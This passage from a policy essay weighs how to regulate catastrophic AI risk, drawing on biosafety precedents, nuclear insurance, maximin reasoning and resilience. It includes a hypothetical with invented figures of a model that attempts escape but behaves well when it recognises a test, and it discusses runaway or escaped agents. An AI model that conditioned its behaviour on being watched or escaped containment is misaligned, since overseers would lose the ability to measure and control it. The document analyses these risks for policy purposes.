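NIH relaxed its rules on K-12 as evidence accumulated, including from the polyoma experiments on mice. K-12 changed little from year to year, so a result from 1979 was still useful in 1983. AI developers replace their models within months, and a safe result for one model may be little evidence about the next. Kolt warns that testers see only the abilities they test for. He cites a model that went from failing logic and maths questions to answering them with near-perfect accuracy merely because it was trained for longer.

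Unlike a bacterium, an AI model could also behave better because it knows it is being tested. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a model tries to escape once in 1,000 tasks, except when it recognises a test, which it does nine times in ten. Testers would then see an average of one attempt in 10,000 tests, with more than one chance in three of seeing none. The same number of real tasks would produce about ten attempts.

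Four kinds of evidence might do for AI some of what the mice did for K-12.

| Evidence | What it could justify | When it would expire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A long record of safe use by one unchanged model | Lighter duties for that model | When somebody retrains it or gives it new tools |
| Published predictions about each new model's behaviour that repeatedly come true | Fewer tests for the next model | At the first important failure |
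| Matching results in tests and in records of real use | More reliance on the tests | When the two begin to differ |
| Drills in which staff find and stop a harmless program hidden in their systems | A longer permitted time for stopping an agent | When models can hide better than the program |

The record of an unchanged AI model is closest to the precedent of *E. coli* K-12. NIH exempted work with particular organisms, and a regulator could likewise exempt particular models. Users of older models would benefit first, while the newest models stayed under the full rules. Even a very large record with no escapes would set only an upper limit on how often the model escapes, just as the clean record of reactor pipes sets only an upper limit on how often they break.

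Successful predictions would be more valuable, because they could support a judgment about a model that nobody has used yet. A developer would have to submit its predictions to a regulator in advance, so that it could not publish only the ones that came true. Building a convincing record would also take several generations of models, and a sudden jump in ability could make that record irrelevant.

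Rules might also relax because the benefits of AI have grown. Arbel and colleagues suggest easing them in an emergency, such as an approaching asteroid or an exceptionally deadly pandemic. They recognise that developers might then have too little time to build what was needed, but don't think being slightly better prepared justifies having no rules. A law with such an exception would need to specify who can declare an emergency, since a company or government under pressure could declare one too readily.

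### The cost of a mistaken rule

If the danger turns out to be small, people will have waited needlessly for better medicines and other benefits. Suppose that AI would save 100,000 lives a year and that licensing delays it by three months. The delay would then lead to 25,000 deaths. If the feared catastrophe would kill a billion people, licensing would have to lower the chance of that catastrophe by more than one in 40,000 to save more lives than the delay loses. These figures are invented, and nobody can reliably estimate a change in risk that small.

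Arbel and colleagues avoid this estimate by recommending a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. They favour regulation because slower progress is better than extinction and later generations can still accelerate development. Their case is strongest when the rule imposes little burden and is easy to reverse. But maximin favours the same policy whether the chance of extinction is one in a hundred or one in a trillion, unless someone first decides which dangers are plausible enough to count. The choice also depends on which disasters are considered. If a delay left people without a defence against some other deadly threat, licensing would also have a catastrophic worst case.

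A mistaken rule can also protect large companies from competition, because smaller ones can less easily afford lawyers, audits and insurance. Prices in 2026 give some reason to doubt some scholars' view that the industry will have only a few firms whatever the law does. At advertised prices, a long hacking test cost AISI's researchers about $85 with the older Anthropic models they used for comparison, and would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models did not always perform as well, and the Manhattan Institute says Chinese models benefit from state subsidies. Even so, a licence requirement that stopped companies from publishing model weights would remove much of this competition.

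Rivalry between states gives a country more to lose by regulating alone. The Straits Times reports that the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese in October 2026, and that Airbnb uses a Chinese model for customer service. If American rules made American models slower to appear or more expensive, some customers would switch to models the rules did not cover. Arbel and colleagues reply that China and the EU had regulated AI development more actively than the United States when they wrote. They add that an American law could make an international agreement easier by showing that the country was serious. This fairly answers the claim that the United States would be acting alone, but other countries' laws help only if they cover the same danger.

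A light duty to isolate agents during tests would not delay a finished product by much. A small company could meet it, and it would give a rival state little advantage.

### Licensing, insurance and resilience

Several scholars accept that governments should act before a catastrophe but disagree about how. Kolt wants regulators to plan for worst cases and give them more weight when comparing costs and benefits. He also recommends varied policies that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, which applies the lesson of common-cause failures to law. If every rule depends on companies reporting honestly, for example, one dishonest company can defeat them all. Arbel and colleagues also want varied rules but put more weight on approval in advance, because courts act slowly and victims may be unable to trace harm to a developer.

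Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws on the nuclear industry's insurance system to propose rules for AI developers. Only developers would be liable for a "critical AI occurrence", an event that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses, and they would be liable whether or not they had been careless. The law would cap the amount they owed, and every developer would have to buy insurance. Trout mentions $200 billion as a level above which raising the cap would probably reduce activity without making developers more careful.

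Trout argues for compulsory insurance because a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability alone won't make it careful enough. The most successful developers may also be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay for the risk now. Insurers would have reasons to inspect developers and to fund safety research. In the nuclear industry, a self-regulatory body that works alongside the insurers once got a company's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by telling the company's board and the NRC about warnings the two executives had ignored.

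The proposal is more generous to victims than Price-Anderson was in 1957, but finding the money would be hard. Under the Paris Convention, an international treaty on nuclear liability, cover starts with €700 million of private insurance and governments add at least €800 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). The total is less than a hundredth of Trout's figure. The paper also predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

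Open models would be especially hard to insure. If the developer alone were liable for anything users did with modified copies, few insurers would cover that liability, and the law would in effect ban publishing such models. A foreign developer with no American assets could ignore the insurance requirement. Insurance also can't compensate anyone for a permanent loss of control on the scale of human extinction. Trout limits the proposal to insurable losses and does not offer it as a substitute for regulation.

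Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They made this their main approach to catastrophic risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they also argued that drastic controls could make matters worse. In their later essay they recommend rewarding people who report software flaws, helping hospitals and power grids that cannot defend themselves, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whichever country a model comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the American government's abandoned attempt to restrict encryption software, which now protects online banking and shopping.

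Their objection to "extraordinary" intervention only partly applies to loss of control. One of their criteria for such an intervention is that it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses. But a developer whose own agents break into another company's systems is much more directly responsible. A duty to isolate those agents is therefore easier to justify by that criterion than a ban on publishing a model. Resilience would also help, because a well-defended hospital is harder for an escaped agent to attack, but it would not help developers notice an escape sooner.

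Klyman and Piliero think governments will have more success limiting conduct than containing the technology. They cite the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted how warships operated near each other without limiting the ships themselves. A similar agreement could require countries to give notice of dangerous AI incidents or of large training runs. They also want rivals to share safety technology, as the United States did when it gave the Soviet Union the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A reliable way to stop runaway agents would also be worth sharing, because an agent that escaped in one country could do damage in the other.
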